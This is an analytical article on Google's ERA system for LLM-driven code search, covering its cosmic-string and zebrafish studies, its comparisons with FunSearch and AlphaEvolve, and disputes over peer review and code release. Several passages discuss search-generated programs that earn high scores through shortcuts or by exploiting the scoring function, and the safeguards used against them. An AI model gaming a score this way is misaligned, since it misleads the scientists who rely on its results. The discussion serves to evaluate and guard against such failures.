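The reply didn't persuade the referee, who answered that preprints without peer review couldn't validate such broad claims. The authors then changed "general problem-solving capability" to "general capability for empirical software optimization". In the published paper, they call the difference between predictive modelling and discovery critical, but still maintain that the underlying system goes well beyond prediction.

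The cosmic string and neural circuit studies test that claim better than the benchmarks do, because in both studies the researchers had to design the score themselves.

### A formula for cosmic strings

Cosmic strings are hypothetical thin defects in space that may have formed in the early universe. A loop of string would vibrate and emit gravitational waves at a basic frequency and its multiples, called harmonics. Interest in cosmic strings revived after astronomers detected a background of gravitational waves by timing the radio pulses of distant stars.

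To predict the background that strings would produce, physicists need the power $P_N$ that a loop emits at each harmonic $N$. For a simple family of loops,

$$P_N = \frac{32G\mu^2}{\pi^3N^2}\,I(N,\alpha)$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $\mu$ is the string's mass per unit length and $\alpha$ is the loop's opening angle. The difficult part is the integral

$$I(N,\alpha)=\int f_N(e_1)\,f_N(e_2)\,d\Omega,\qquad f_N(t)=\frac{1-(-1)^N\cos(N\pi t)}{1-t^2}$$

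It adds up contributions from every direction in which the loop can radiate. The numbers $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the cosines of the angles between that direction and two fixed lines separated by an angle $\alpha$. Along either line, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both zero. The fraction stays finite but has a tall, narrow peak nearby. For $N=100$, it reaches about 114 at 7 degrees from the line and drops to 0 on the line.

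A computer can still calculate the integral accurately for any chosen $N$ and $\alpha$, but physicists lacked a general formula. *Gravitational Radiation Power Spectrum of Garfinkle-Vachaspati Cosmic String Loops* (2024), by the physicist Robert Scherrer and his student David Storm, had a formula only for right-angled loops at large $N$. Scherrer returned to the problem with OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). According to Google Research, that attempt gave only a partial solution, again for right-angled loops.

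Formulas for the integral could be scored against numerical answers. Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, combined ERA's tree search with Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at length before it answers. For each node, Deep Think wrote a piece of mathematics and a Python function that took $N$ and $\alpha$ and returned a value for the integral. The scoring code compared this value with precise numerical integration at random values of $N$ and $\alpha$. If the function crashed or gave a wrong value, the next prompt included the error message and the size of the error. The search tried about 600 candidates, and the automatic check rejected more than 80% of them.

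A function that simply carries out the numerical integration would get a perfect score but give physicists nothing new. The prompt therefore asked for an elegant *closed form*, meaning a formula built from a limited number of standard functions, and a later prompt ruled out numerical integration. But the score measured only the error, not whether a solution followed these instructions, so someone still had to read the derivations.

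Whenever the search found a valid method, the researchers could describe it in the prompt and tell the model not to use it again. They ended up with six methods. The most elegant one starts by writing $f_N$ as a sum of *Legendre polynomials* $P_0, P_2, P_4, \ldots$, a standard set of curves, with coefficients $c_0, c_1, c_2, \ldots$. A known theorem then turns the integral over all directions into a sum:

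$$I = 4\pi\left[c_0^2 + \frac{c_1^2}{5}\,P_2(\cos\alpha) + \frac{c_2^2}{9}\,P_4(\cos\alpha) + \cdots\right]$$

Deep Think began with a related set, the Gegenbauer polynomials, because getting the coefficients directly would mean integrating $f_N$ with its denominator. The formula for the Gegenbauer coefficients multiplies $f_N$ by $1-t^2$, which cancels the denominator and leaves a standard integral. Converting the result back to Legendre polynomials gives $c_0$, $c_1$ and the rest.

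Three of the other methods expand $f_N$ in powers of $t$, and they show why the choice of test values matters in a score. Up to $N$ of about 15, all six methods agree well with the numerical answers. At $N=20$, the power series for the cosine contains terms as large as $10^{26}$, which must cancel to leave a number between −1 and 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the rounding errors are far larger than the answer unless the program carries many more digits. One of the three methods fails completely at $N=20$, but it would have scored as highly as the Gegenbauer method if only small values of $N$ had been tested.

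### How much of the solution came from the search

The abstract describes the AI as "autonomously solving" the problem, but Brenner and colleagues give a more mixed account later in the paper. In the search's version of the Gegenbauer method, each coefficient was an infinite sum. A researcher then opened a new session with a larger version of Deep Think, gave it the results and asked it to check and simplify them. The model found a mistake in one of the other methods. By comparing the corrected method with the Gegenbauer one, it reduced the infinite sum for each coefficient to a finite one. (The formula for the whole integral is still an infinite series.)

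The paper doesn't explain how the mistake got through the scoring. The scoring tested only the Python function, so a correct function could have earned a perfect score even if the written derivation was wrong.

The simplest result also came from people questioning the model. They asked Deep Think for an approximation at large $N$, compared its answer with numerical values, and found that it needed another term. After more prompting, the model produced

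$$I(N,\alpha)\approx\frac{4\pi}{\sin^2\alpha}\left[\gamma+\ln(\pi N\sin\alpha)+\cos\alpha\,\ln\tan\frac{\alpha}{2}\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is about 0.577. For a right-angled loop at $N=100$, this gives 79.5. The approximation improves as $N$ grows. At $N=10$, the exact values still swing visibly around it, depending on whether $N$ is odd or even.

These formulas are new mathematics, so the complaint that ERA had only made predictions no longer holds. They are weaker evidence of what ERA can do by itself. The search found six approaches to the problem, but people directed the sessions that produced the finite coefficients and the large-$N$ formula. Brenner and colleagues also say they aren't claiming that the problem has deep significance for physics.

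### A neural circuit with a known answer

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tests whether ERA can recover a known mechanism. The test uses simZFish, a simulation of a young zebrafish that, like real ones, turns and swims in response to moving stripes. The circuit under study has 36 units. Eight early units receive signals from the eyes and drive 24 middle units, which combine the signals from both eyes. The middle units drive four command units that control swimming and turning.

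ERA had to write a rule that computes the circuit's next state from its current state. The researchers scored each rule by applying it 256 times in a row and measuring its mean absolute error, on a scale where each unit's activity runs from 0 to 1.

They first checked whether the correct rule would get the best score. When they gave the simulator's own equations the signals from the eyes, the error was as small as the computer's rounding allowed. When they removed those signals, the true equations did worse than a naive forecast that activity would stay at its average. Without input, the equations predict that the circuit will settle down to rest, but in the recordings the moving stripes kept it active. A search that used only past activity could therefore have rejected the true equations in favour of the naive forecast. ZAPBench, the benchmark of real zebrafish recordings, could have the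 same problem because it treats brain activity as a series to predict from its own past.

The searches in the new study did receive the eye signals, along with a marker for whether the fish was swimming. They used recordings made with three patterns of moving stripes, and the researchers kept a fourth for a later test. One search used only this data, and its best program, number 422, was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on the first three patterns. A second search also received information about the circuit's wiring.

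| Error of the best program | Without wiring information | With wiring information |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar stripe patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| New stripe pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Influence of each unit on the others | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Recovery from a sudden disturbance, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Recovery from a sudden disturbance, while swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

For the third row, the researchers calculated how a small change in each unit would affect every other unit, then compared the results with the simulator.

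Both programs were nearly perfect on the familiar patterns. The one with wiring information scored slightly better, but the difference of 0.00004 was too small to predict that the other would fail on a new pattern. On the new pattern, program 422's error was about 2,800 times as large as on the familiar ones, or 14% of the full range of activity.

As a simplified example, suppose units A and B are always active together in the training recordings, but only A drives unit C. A rule that predicts C from B will be as accurate as the true one. More recordings of the same patterns won't reveal the error, but a new pattern that activates B without A will. In program 422, the middle units rely heavily on their own past activity, whereas in the simulator they have no memory and respond only to the early units.

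The researchers had set aside 20% of the familiar recordings for testing, and program 422 did well on those too. A comment in its code describes one setting as chosen "for OOD robustness", meaning good performance on unfamiliar data. Neither the test on familiar recordings nor the comments would have revealed the problem.

Choosing the program with the best score also made the result worse in this case. Among the 50 top-scoring programs from the search without wiring information, the median error on the new pattern was about 0.008, while the best-scoring program's error was 17 times as large. But even a fairly good result on one new pattern doesn't prove that a model works for the right reason. The median error in that group for how units influence one another was 7.58, so the typical program hadn't found the right mechanism either.

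### What the wiring information gave away

The wiring information included a table of which early units connect to which middle units, but not how strong each connection was or whether it excited or inhibited the unit it reached. ERA's best program recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition, with roughly the right relative strengths.

Besides the wiring diagram, the prompt explained that swimming changes how the early units update, matched each early unit to its visual signal, and stated that the middle units don't depend on their own past. That last statement rules out the shortcut that program 422 used. In their reply to Referee 1, the authors wrote that ERA had discovered the circuit's mechanisms autonomously, which leaves out how much of the structure people had supplied.

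The researchers' first attempts produced programs in several incompatible frameworks, so they wrote a fixed template. They also saved time by training each candidate on runs of 32 steps, which they had found were enough to identify programs that worked over 256 steps.

The study shows that ERA can fill in missing parts of a mechanism, which goes beyond ordinary forecasting, but not that it can discover an unknown mechanism. The simulator's code already contained the answer, and the researchers could observe every relevant signal. In a real brain, a microscope can't detect some of the signals that drive a circuit, and nobody has the true equations to compare with.

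Lueckmann and colleagues recommend three changes for work on real brains: predicting neurons' activity from that of the sensory neurons that drive them, judging models mainly on new stimuli, and using the physical wiring to limit what a model can do. They expect the release of a detailed wiring map of the ZAPBench fish, which would let researchers try this on a living animal's circuits.

### Carbon dioxide, runoff, solar panels and retail sales

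Satellites designed to measure carbon dioxide, such as NASA's OCO-2, cover only a tiny part of the Earth's surface and return to each place every 16 days. The weather satellite GOES-East scans a whole hemisphere every 10 minutes, but it wasn't designed to measure carbon dioxide. Google Research describes a neural network, developed with ERA, that estimates carbon dioxide from GOES-East's data. For each pixel, the network uses 16 wavelength bands, weather data for the lower atmosphere, the angle of the sun and the day of the year.

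The network learned from measurements by OCO-2 and a similar instrument, OCO-3. The obvious score is its error against those measurements, though Google's announcement doesn't give a formula. To check the maps, the team compared them with OCO-2 data from other years and with measurements from a network of ground stations. The ground stations are the stronger check because they use different instruments. Google says both comparisons confirm that the model captures real variation, but gives no error figures.

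These checks may still miss shortcuts. Carbon dioxide rises and falls with the seasons, so a model could do fairly well from the date alone, even in years it had never seen. It could also learn that city-like pixels tend to have more of the gas. A map would then show a plume over Los Angeles even on a day when the wind had blown it away. Retraining the network without the satellite's wavelength bands would show how much it learns from them.

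In the solar study, researchers searched for three-dimensional panel shapes and scored each one by the energy it captured. According to Dorfman and Brenner, the researchers combined ERA with Antigravity, Google's programming tool for AI agents, and arrived at a fan of 500 triangles that traps scattered light without casting shade backward. The announcement describes no test of a physical panel.

An engineer would also want to know whether the score took the amount of panel into account, which the announcement doesn't specify. Suppose a flat one-square-metre panel captures 1 unit of energy, and a folded shape on the same patch of ground uses three square metres of panel to capture 1.5 units. The folded shape is 50% better per square metre of ground but only half as good per square metre of panel. It might suit a small roof, where space is scarce, but be a waste of money in a desert.

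For retail sales, ERA wrote a model that forecasts monthly figures from economic indicators, past sales, consumer sentiment and Google search trends. Dorfman and Brenner report that it matched or beat a commercial consensus forecast and one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They don't name the error measure or specify whether the model made its forecasts before the sales figures came out. The government revises economic data, as hospitals do with admissions, so a retrospective test that used revised figures would give ERA the same unfair advantage it had in the COVID-19 study.

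The announcement is meant to describe five new papers but covers only four projects. The missing one appears to be a study of *runoff*, the water that flows off land into rivers. The acknowledgements credit it to Ignacio Lopez-Gomez, Michael Brenner and Tapio Schneider but give no score, independent check or result.

The human contribution to these projects is also hard to judge, because Google doesn't describe which inputs, physical constraints or design choices came from people and which came from ERA. It names only eight people who led the carbon dioxide work, five who led the retail work and three who wrote the solar paper. The carbon dioxide maps are the best supported of the four projects' results, because only they come with a clearly described check against independent measurements.

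### Guarding against a misleading score

Another referee warned in the *Peer Review File* that systems like ERA can exploit chance correlations or earn a high score without doing the intended job. The authors guarded against this mainly by keeping test results away from the search and having people read the winning code. How well these safeguards work depends on why the score is misleading.

Fresh data guards well against *overfitting*, where a program fits accidental features of the data that guided the search. Retail sales forecasts are especially prone to overfitting because each year adds only 12 monthly figures. If 500 programs each had an even chance of beating the consensus forecast in any month, about 10 of them would beat it in at least 10 of 12 months by luck.

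To expose a shortcut, new data must come from different conditions. The zebrafish researchers exposed program 422's shortcut by changing the stripes. A similar test for the carbon dioxide maps would use days when the amount of gas differed sharply from the usual level for that season and place, such as during a large wildfire.

Adding known structure can prevent some shortcuts during the search, as the wiring information did. But the structure may be wrong. The simulated fish came with a perfect wiring diagram, while a map of a real brain may contain mistakes or omit chemical signals that don't follow the wiring. The search would then find only the best of the wrong models. One precaution is to run a second search without the added structure and compare the resulting models under new conditions.

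Neither kind of fresh data helps much when the score is flawed, because the new results are graded with the same score. The gene study had this problem because its search and final test relied on the same kind of cell-type label.

The remedy in such cases is to change the score. Google's disease-forecasting team switched to a logarithmic scale so that programs couldn't do well while neglecting small states. But on that scale, forecasting 1 admission when there are 2 counts as much as forecasting 1,000 when there are 2,000, although only the larger mistake could leave a hospital system short of beds.

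The authors told the referees that it is a normal part of science to revise a score and try again when a program scores well but misses the real goal. Each revision also lets people adapt the score to results they have already seen. After several rounds, the data they have been looking at is no longer a fair test, even if no program trained on it. The cosmic string team could generate new test cases by choosing new values of $N$ and $\alpha$, but forecasters have to wait for new data. Google's live forecasts tested the revised disease score on such data.

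## How ERA differs from earlier systems that evolve code

ERA's basic loop is decades old. In *genetic programming*, a computer keeps a population of programs, scores each with a *fitness function* and uses the better ones as parents of new programs. A new program comes either from *mutation*, a random change to one parent, or from *crossover*, which combines pieces of two parents.

Suppose one forecasting program returns `last_week + 0.5 * trend` and another returns `1.1 * last_year`. A mutation might change the 0.5 to 7, and crossover might produce `last_week + 0.5 * last_year`. Most such edits make the forecast worse. Random edits are also unlikely to produce something like a correction for public holidays, because it requires many changes that are useless on their own.

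Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) also point out, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, that someone has to decide which edits to allow, and that choosing well takes knowledge of the problem and its likely solution. A language model has already learned common patterns from human code, so it can write the whole holiday correction in one edit.

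In 2022, ELM (Evolution through Large Models) used a language model to mutate programs. The programs built two-dimensional virtual robots, which scored higher the farther they moved. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit ELM as the first study to show that a language model and an automatic score can form a self-improving loop. LMX (language model crossover) followed in 2023. It puts several examples in the prompt and has the model write another. Its developers also used it on formulas, sentences and images.

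Many systems already evolved code when Google submitted the ERA paper. A referee named three from 2024 that the first manuscript had left out: EoH and ReEvo, which evolve rules of thumb for optimization problems, and LLaMEA, which evolves general-purpose optimization algorithms.

### FunSearch

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, used this approach on open mathematical problems. One was the *cap set* problem, which asks how many points of a certain grid one can choose without any three lying on a line. The user writes most of the program, and FunSearch evolves one short function, such as the rule that decides which point to add next. It works like this:

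1. Store every program that runs correctly on one of several *islands*, which are populations that evolve separately.
2. Pick an island at random and draw two of its programs, favouring those with high scores and short code.
3. Show the model the two programs, worse one first, labelled as versions 0 and 1. The model writes version 2.
4. Run and score the new program, and store it on the same island.
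5. Every four hours, delete all programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. Restart each of these islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

In step 2, FunSearch groups programs that have the same scores on every test input. It picks group $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The *temperature* $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. It falls as an island gains programs, then jumps back to its starting value at regular intervals.

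The four programs from the earlier example of ERA's tree search show how this differs from ERA's rule. Program A was the root, B and C were rewrites of A, and D was a rewrite of B. The table treats each program as its own group and uses two temperatures chosen for illustration.

| Program | Score | Chance in FunSearch, T = 0.05 | Chance in FunSearch, T = 0.01 | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.70 | 53% | 98% | Rewrites it next |
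| C | 0.66 | 24% | 1.8% | Turns to it if B's rewrites keep failing |
| D | 0.64 | 16% | 0.2% | Could choose it later |
| A | 0.60 | 7% | 0.004% | Never chooses it again |

FunSearch needed about a million programs to get its published results. Even so, only 4 of 140 runs found its record cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions.

### AIDE and AlphaEvolve

AIDE, which ERA beat on Kaggle, is the closest of these systems to ERA in form. Like ERA, it writes machine-learning programs and keeps its attempts in a tree. It starts with several independent drafts, then either repairs a program that crashed or improves the best one so far. ERA's rule for choosing which program to revise differs mainly in that it moves to other good programs when the best one stops yielding improvements.

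AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind. It can change entire files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe these steps:

1. Store programs in a database with their scores and outputs.
2. Draw one program as the parent and several others as "inspirations".
3. Put them all in a prompt with their results, instructions and any background the user supplies.
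4. Have a language model propose edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. Most calls go to a fast model, with occasional suggestions from a stronger one.
5. Test the new program on easy cases, and go on to harder ones only if it does well.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 1969 method needed.

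Novikov and colleagues don't publish the exact rule for choosing parents. They say only that the database draws on islands and on an algorithm called *MAP-Elites*, which sorts programs into the cells of a grid by features such as length and keeps only the best program in each cell. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes how OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, combines the two. Each island has its own grid, and a new program enters an occupied cell only if it scores higher than the current program.

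Suppose a 10-line seasonal average has a forecast error of 9 and a 200-line neural network has an error of 12. A grid that sorts programs by length keeps both because they fall in different cells. It would reject another 10-line program with an error of 10, because the seasonal average already in that cell has a lower error.

Two of AlphaEvolve's features address problems that ERA ran into. One of them, testing programs in stages, could have caught ERA's gene-data programs that ran out of memory on the full benchmark.

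AlphaEvolve can also use several scores at once, whereas ERA averaged 13 metrics into one number for the gene task. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often helps even when the user cares about only one, perhaps because programs that do well on different scores give the model more varied examples. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends three to five scores, so an AlphaEvolve user could give the gene task separate scores for mixing batches, keeping cell types together and preserving other biology.

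### The AI Scientist-v2

The AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI and its academic partners, also searches a tree of programs, but its final product is a research paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) call this design the system's "template-free" mode, in which it writes its own starting code. The search has four stages: get a basic experiment working, tune its settings, carry out the research plan and run ablations. The best program from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.

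The system then writes and reviews the paper. After people picked out the most promising papers, Yamada and colleagues submitted three to a machine-learning workshop. One scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned.

With ERA, a scientist chooses the problem, interprets the results and writes them up. This makes ERA's results easier to check, because a reader can rerun a forecasting program and recompute its error, whereas deciding whether a paper's idea is worthwhile takes judgement.

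### The designs side by side

| System | What it keeps | How it chooses a parent | What the model sees | Programs tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Working programs on islands, with the weaker half of the islands wiped every four hours | Random draw that favours high scores and short code | Two earlier programs | About a million |
| AIDE | A tree of attempts | Usually the best program so far | The chosen program and notes on earlier attempts | No figure given for the Kaggle comparison |
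| AlphaEvolve | A database based on islands and MAP-Elites | Exact rule unpublished | The parent, several other programs, their results and background material | Thousands |
| ERA | Every program, in one tree | The PUCT rule, which combines rank with a bonus for few visits | One program with its score and logs, and often a research idea | Usually 300 to 2,000 |

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve show the model several programs at once, so any rewrite can combine ideas from different programs. ERA shows the model one program per call and combines methods only between searches, using a written comparison of two finished programs. ERA's recombination also differs from language model crossover (LMX) in this way, though a referee thought the two were similar.

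Putting only one program in each prompt, as ERA does, isn't clearly an advantage. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two programs in the prompt worked better than one, and that adding more helped little. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* reports no such test for ERA. Adding a second program from the tree to each prompt would be an easy experiment.

ERA seems to have a clearer advantage in how few programs it generates. In the *Peer Review File*, a referee suggested that tree search may need far fewer attempts than FunSearch did. The authors agreed and said the same was true of AlphaEvolve, but added that they were still running comparisons and weren't ready to say so definitively.

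The table can't support that claim, because the systems worked on different problems with different models. AlphaEvolve also needed only thousands of programs, compared with millions for FunSearch, and it didn't use ERA's tree search. Like ERA, it used stronger models than FunSearch and put much more information in the prompts. The size of a search is also partly a setting. Google Cloud's version of AlphaEvolve tries 100 programs by default and allows up to 100,000.

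### Whether evolutionary systems discard old programs

The authors told the referees that ERA differs from earlier systems in two main ways. One, they said, is that ERA keeps every program and can go back to any of them, while evolutionary systems inherently discard programs that aren't selected for the next generation.

FunSearch can lose a slow-starting method that might have done well later, because it deletes every program on an island when it resets that island. But it doesn't replace its programs generation by generation, so between resets even a poor program stays on its island and has some chance of becoming a parent.

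The published descriptions of AlphaEvolve don't settle whether a program can always be chosen as a parent later. Novikov and colleagues say the main purpose of its database is to "optimally resurface previously explored ideas", which is close to what the ERA team claims for its tree. Google Cloud says AlphaEvolve logs the source code of every program and adds each one to the selection pool once it has a score. But a program could stay in the log after it stops being eligible as a parent, and the same document mentions settings for reseeding islands, which could remove programs from the pool.

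The claim fits some other systems better. According to *GAE* (2026), OpenEvolve adds a program to its archive only if it beats the program already in its cell. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes DeepEvolve, which by default keeps at most 25 algorithms across five islands.

A system that deletes programs can explore more widely than one that keeps them all, because exploration depends more on which stored programs a system can still use than on whether it keeps every program. In a tree of 500 programs, ERA's rule picks from only about the top 7%. The neural network with an error of 12 would stay in ERA's tree forever but probably never be rewritten again. A grid might still have a place for it even after discarding hundreds of better programs, and FunSearch could return to it until the next reset.

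*CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some evidence that this kind of variety helps. Its developers compared two forms of MAP-Elites with a simple population that admitted a new program only if it beat the worst member, and found MAP-Elites "clearly necessary" to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. Like the simple population, ERA does not measure how different two programs are, although its bonus for rarely visited programs spreads the search somewhat. CodeEvolve was tested on mathematical problems such as packing shapes, so the result may not hold for forecasting or gene data.

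The published paper makes a narrower claim than the authors' reply did. It contrasts ERA with beam search and a (1+λ) evolution strategy. It also says that ERA differs from attempts to add language models to genetic programming, but doesn't explain how.

### Starting from ideas in the literature

The other claimed difference is that ERA starts from research ideas and so "uniquely incorporates unstructured domain knowledge", while evolutionary systems usually start from simple rules or restrictive code templates. The published paper also describes AlphaEvolve as lacking the "idea exploration required for scientific problem solving".

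AlphaEvolve could already use such ideas. In May 2025, almost four months before the ERA preprint, Novikov and colleagues wrote that users could include equations, instructions and PDFs of relevant papers in AlphaEvolve's prompts. They also reported that for some matrix sizes, adding their own ideas to the starting program improved the results. Before language models, some researchers put expert knowledge into genetic programming by using formal grammars to limit which programs the search could produce.

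RHEA, from November 2024, is a closer precedent for combining experts' ideas, and a referee called it the nearest in spirit to ERA. It first turns experts' models into neural networks of a common form, then evolves combinations of those networks. To combine a seasonal forecast with one based on how fast a virus spreads, RHEA would train a separate network to imitate each forecast, then mix the networks. ERA would instead ask a language model to explain how the two forecasting programs differ and then write a new program.

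ERA has the advantage of producing ordinary code that a scientist can read, and it needs only descriptions of the experts' models, not the models themselves. But RHEA's networks imitate what those models actually do, whereas ERA's program may leave out part of a method, as several of its COVID-19 programs did. The authors promised in February 2026 to discuss RHEA, but they added the discussion only after the referee noticed that the revised manuscript still didn't mention RHEA.

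Later systems made literature research part of the process. DeepEvolve, released a month after the ERA preprint, uses language models to plan and carry out a literature search, write a proposal, and then write and debug the code. The ERA team instead ran Gemini Deep Research separately and filtered its proposals by hand.

The AI Scientist comes up with its own ideas, then searches the literature and discards any that are too close to an existing paper. This suits a system meant to write original papers, but a forecaster who only wants a lower error has no reason to reject a method because it has already been published. ERA draws on published methods, and its best gene program came from combining two of them.

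Other systems also use outside ideas, but ERA's team tested them unusually thoroughly, running well over a hundred searches and counting the successes for each source. Novikov and colleagues list papers as one possible kind of background material, but that alone doesn't show how much papers help.

### The dispute over novelty

The referees disagreed about how new ERA was. One called the tree-based guidance and the use of initial ideas novel, but said that people who study evolutionary computation wouldn't find the results surprising. Another wrote that AlphaEvolve, FunSearch and ADAS (a system that designs AI agents automatically) use "very similar abstractions", and that the authors hadn't clearly distinguished their own algorithm from these. This referee added that if the real contribution was a set of new applications, the authors should say so.

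A third referee objected to the first manuscript's claim that ERA "generalizes" FunSearch. The referee considered ERA a different kind of search, not a broader version of FunSearch. The authors agreed and changed the text.

They also agreed that their main contribution was not algorithmic. They listed three others: beating human performance on a wide range of scientific problems, turning descriptions from papers into programs that often outperform the originals, and combining methods to produce better ones.

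ERA's developers still maintained that, to their knowledge, tree search was new for this type of problem. This claim is hard to accept because AIDE came earlier, and they later called it "a prior LLM-based tree-search method". Their selection rule may be new. The ERA paper also calls ERA "novel in its LLM-driven rewriting approach", although ELM had used a language model to rewrite programs four years before the paper came out.

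The paper's claim about scientific problems is stronger, but it depends on what counts as science. The paper says ERA is the first system, as far as its authors know, to beat human performance across a wide range of relevant and well-studied scientific problems. A year earlier, AlphaEvolve had matched the best known results on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on them in about 20%. It had also improved several parts of Google's computing systems. ERA was tested mostly on measured data, where mistakes such as using revised hospital records can make a program look better than it is. Mathematical constructions are easier to verify, for example by counting the multiplications an algorithm uses.

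### The missing comparison with AlphaEvolve

The referee who compared ERA with AlphaEvolve wanted to see ERA run on AlphaEvolve's tasks: finding mathematical constructions, speeding up low-level code for AI chips, and scheduling jobs in data centres. The referee also wanted an explanation if AlphaEvolve, FunSearch or ADAS couldn't run on ERA's tasks.

The authors answered that different groups at Google had developed ERA and AlphaEvolve independently. AlphaEvolve was mainly for mathematics, they said, and ERA was for data science and scientific computing. They said internal comparisons had found the performance of the two "largely similar", and that the AlphaEvolve team's preliminary results agreed. They gave no scores, tasks or budgets, and said a detailed comparison was beyond the scope of the paper.

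The reply also quoted a sentence for the discussion section, which said that more research was needed to decide how the two approaches compare. The published discussion doesn't contain that sentence. The paper calls AlphaEvolve "similar in spirit" but doesn't mention that Google had compared it with ERA and found little difference.

That is a significant omission. If the two systems perform about equally, a scientist could choose between them on cost or convenience. It would also suggest that ERA's results owe more to the language model, the scoring and the research ideas than to tree search. But "largely similar" could cover a gap of several percent, which is as large as some of ERA's leads over published methods. (Google has since used the two systems together.)

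A useful test would give both systems the same language model, starting program, background material and computing budget. It should include tasks from each system's previous work, such as forecasting influenza and multiplying matrices, and repeat each search several times. Otherwise, ERA might win only because its prompts were better or it had been tuned on similar problems.

### Newer systems and comparisons

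*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used AlphaEvolve, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. Outsiders can examine the components of such systems more easily than those of Google's internal tools. CodeEvolve's developers, for example, compared their best solutions with AlphaEvolve's and then changed one component of their system at a time. Comparing best solutions shows which system found better ones, but not which would do better with equal resources.

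Some newer systems use a *coding agent* to rewrite programs. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run code for many steps before it submits a result. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes one such system, Vesper, which gives each selected program to an agent. The agent works in its own copy of the project and can look up earlier programs in the database. In ERA, the model writes each new version in a single reply, and the program runs only after the reply is finished. An agent can fix a missing import before submitting, so it should waste fewer attempts than ERA did in the satellite-image search, where about 30% of the programs crashed. But each agent attempt uses more computation, so it would be unfair to compare the two systems by the number of programs they try.

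Vesper also has a second agent that rejects programs exploiting the scoring function. Only programs that pass this check enter the database, along with summaries and ideas for improving them. The ERA team mostly relied on people reading the winning programs to find such exploits. Checking during the search prevents later rewrites from building on a program that exploits the scoring function, but it could also remove a good program by mistake.

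*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (July 2026) compares harnesses, the software around a language model that chooses parent programs, builds prompts and runs programs. It concludes that no harness is best in every case. The study separates OpenEvolve into parts, including its islands, its archive of top programs, its occasional random choices and the extra programs in its prompts. Researchers could study ERA in the same way by replacing the PUCT rule with FunSearch's random draw or a MAP-Elites grid while leaving the model, prompts and scoring unchanged.

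## What outsiders can run, check and use

Outside researchers needed ERA's code to run that experiment. When *Nature*'s referees first read the paper, Google had published the programs that ERA wrote but not the code for the search that produced them, and several referees objected. Referee 1 pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* requires authors to share their code unless they clearly disclose a restriction, and found no such disclosure. In February 2026, the authors submitted a *reference implementation*, a plain version of the algorithm for others to read and build on. They said it "enables replication of the paper results".

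### What Google has released

Achuan-2's copy of Google's repository, from July 2026, has a guide to what was public by then:

| Part of the system | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|
| Winning programs | Code from the experiments, on the project's website |
| Search trees | Browsable trees for several searches, with the code changes at each node |
| Search algorithm | A Python version of Algorithm 1 |
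| Complete example | A search on a Kaggle task, predicting house prices in California |
| Scientific tasks | Example notebooks for two tasks |
| Later projects | A folder covering eight papers that apply ERA |

The house-price example needs only Python, a few common packages and a key for Google's Gemini service. To forecast hospital admissions instead, the epidemiologist from the first section would need her own sandbox and her own versions of the two functions that prompt the model and score its programs. Algorithm 1 maximizes the score, so she would probably have to reverse the sign of her forecast error.

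The guide lists no tool for recombining methods and no scoring code for the other scientific tasks. The software that let Google run many programs in parallel also seems to be missing.

Outsiders can rebuild parts of ERA. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, the paper's supplement includes the Kaggle prompt, the prompt for summarising papers and the instructions for the AI tools that proposed ideas. It also includes both recombination prompts, so a competent programmer could automate recombination without Google's implementation.

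The scoring code is harder to replace exactly because it contains many small choices, such as how long a program may run and what to do with missing data. Any of them could change which program scores best. Referee 7, however, thought rebuilding the code wouldn't be too difficult, since the tasks are standard benchmarks.

### The referees' verdicts on the revised code

Four referees commented on the code that the authors submitted in February:

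| Referee | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | Can't reproduce the results: the code imports packages that aren't public and has no instructions or examples |
| 4 | Ran the basic example easily after changing one line, but doubted that anyone could reproduce the results without all the prompts and model settings |
| 6 | Can't reproduce any experiment in the paper: the code is a "generic" tree search |
| 7 | Looks sufficient for implementing the algorithm and applying it to new problems, though the referee didn't run it |

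These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Referees 4 and 7 found the algorithm usable, but neither said the code could reproduce the paper's results. The authors' claim that the code enables replication was therefore too strong.

Referee 6, the most critical, listed what was missing: the system that builds prompts, its connection to the search, the sandbox and scoring software, the recombination tools, and the settings for each of the six benchmarks. The referee asked the authors either to release the full system or to explain which parts they couldn't release and why.

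The published replies skip from Referee 4 to Referee 7, so readers don't know why Google held these parts back. The team did answer Referee 1, saying it had submitted code and examples in a "capsule" on Code Ocean, a service for sharing research code that others can run. Referee 1 found no examples while Referee 4 ran one, perhaps because they looked at different files.

Referee 1 still recommended against publication, objecting to the paper's claims rather than its code. In the first round, the referee had called the missing code "only a downside" and not a reason for rejection.

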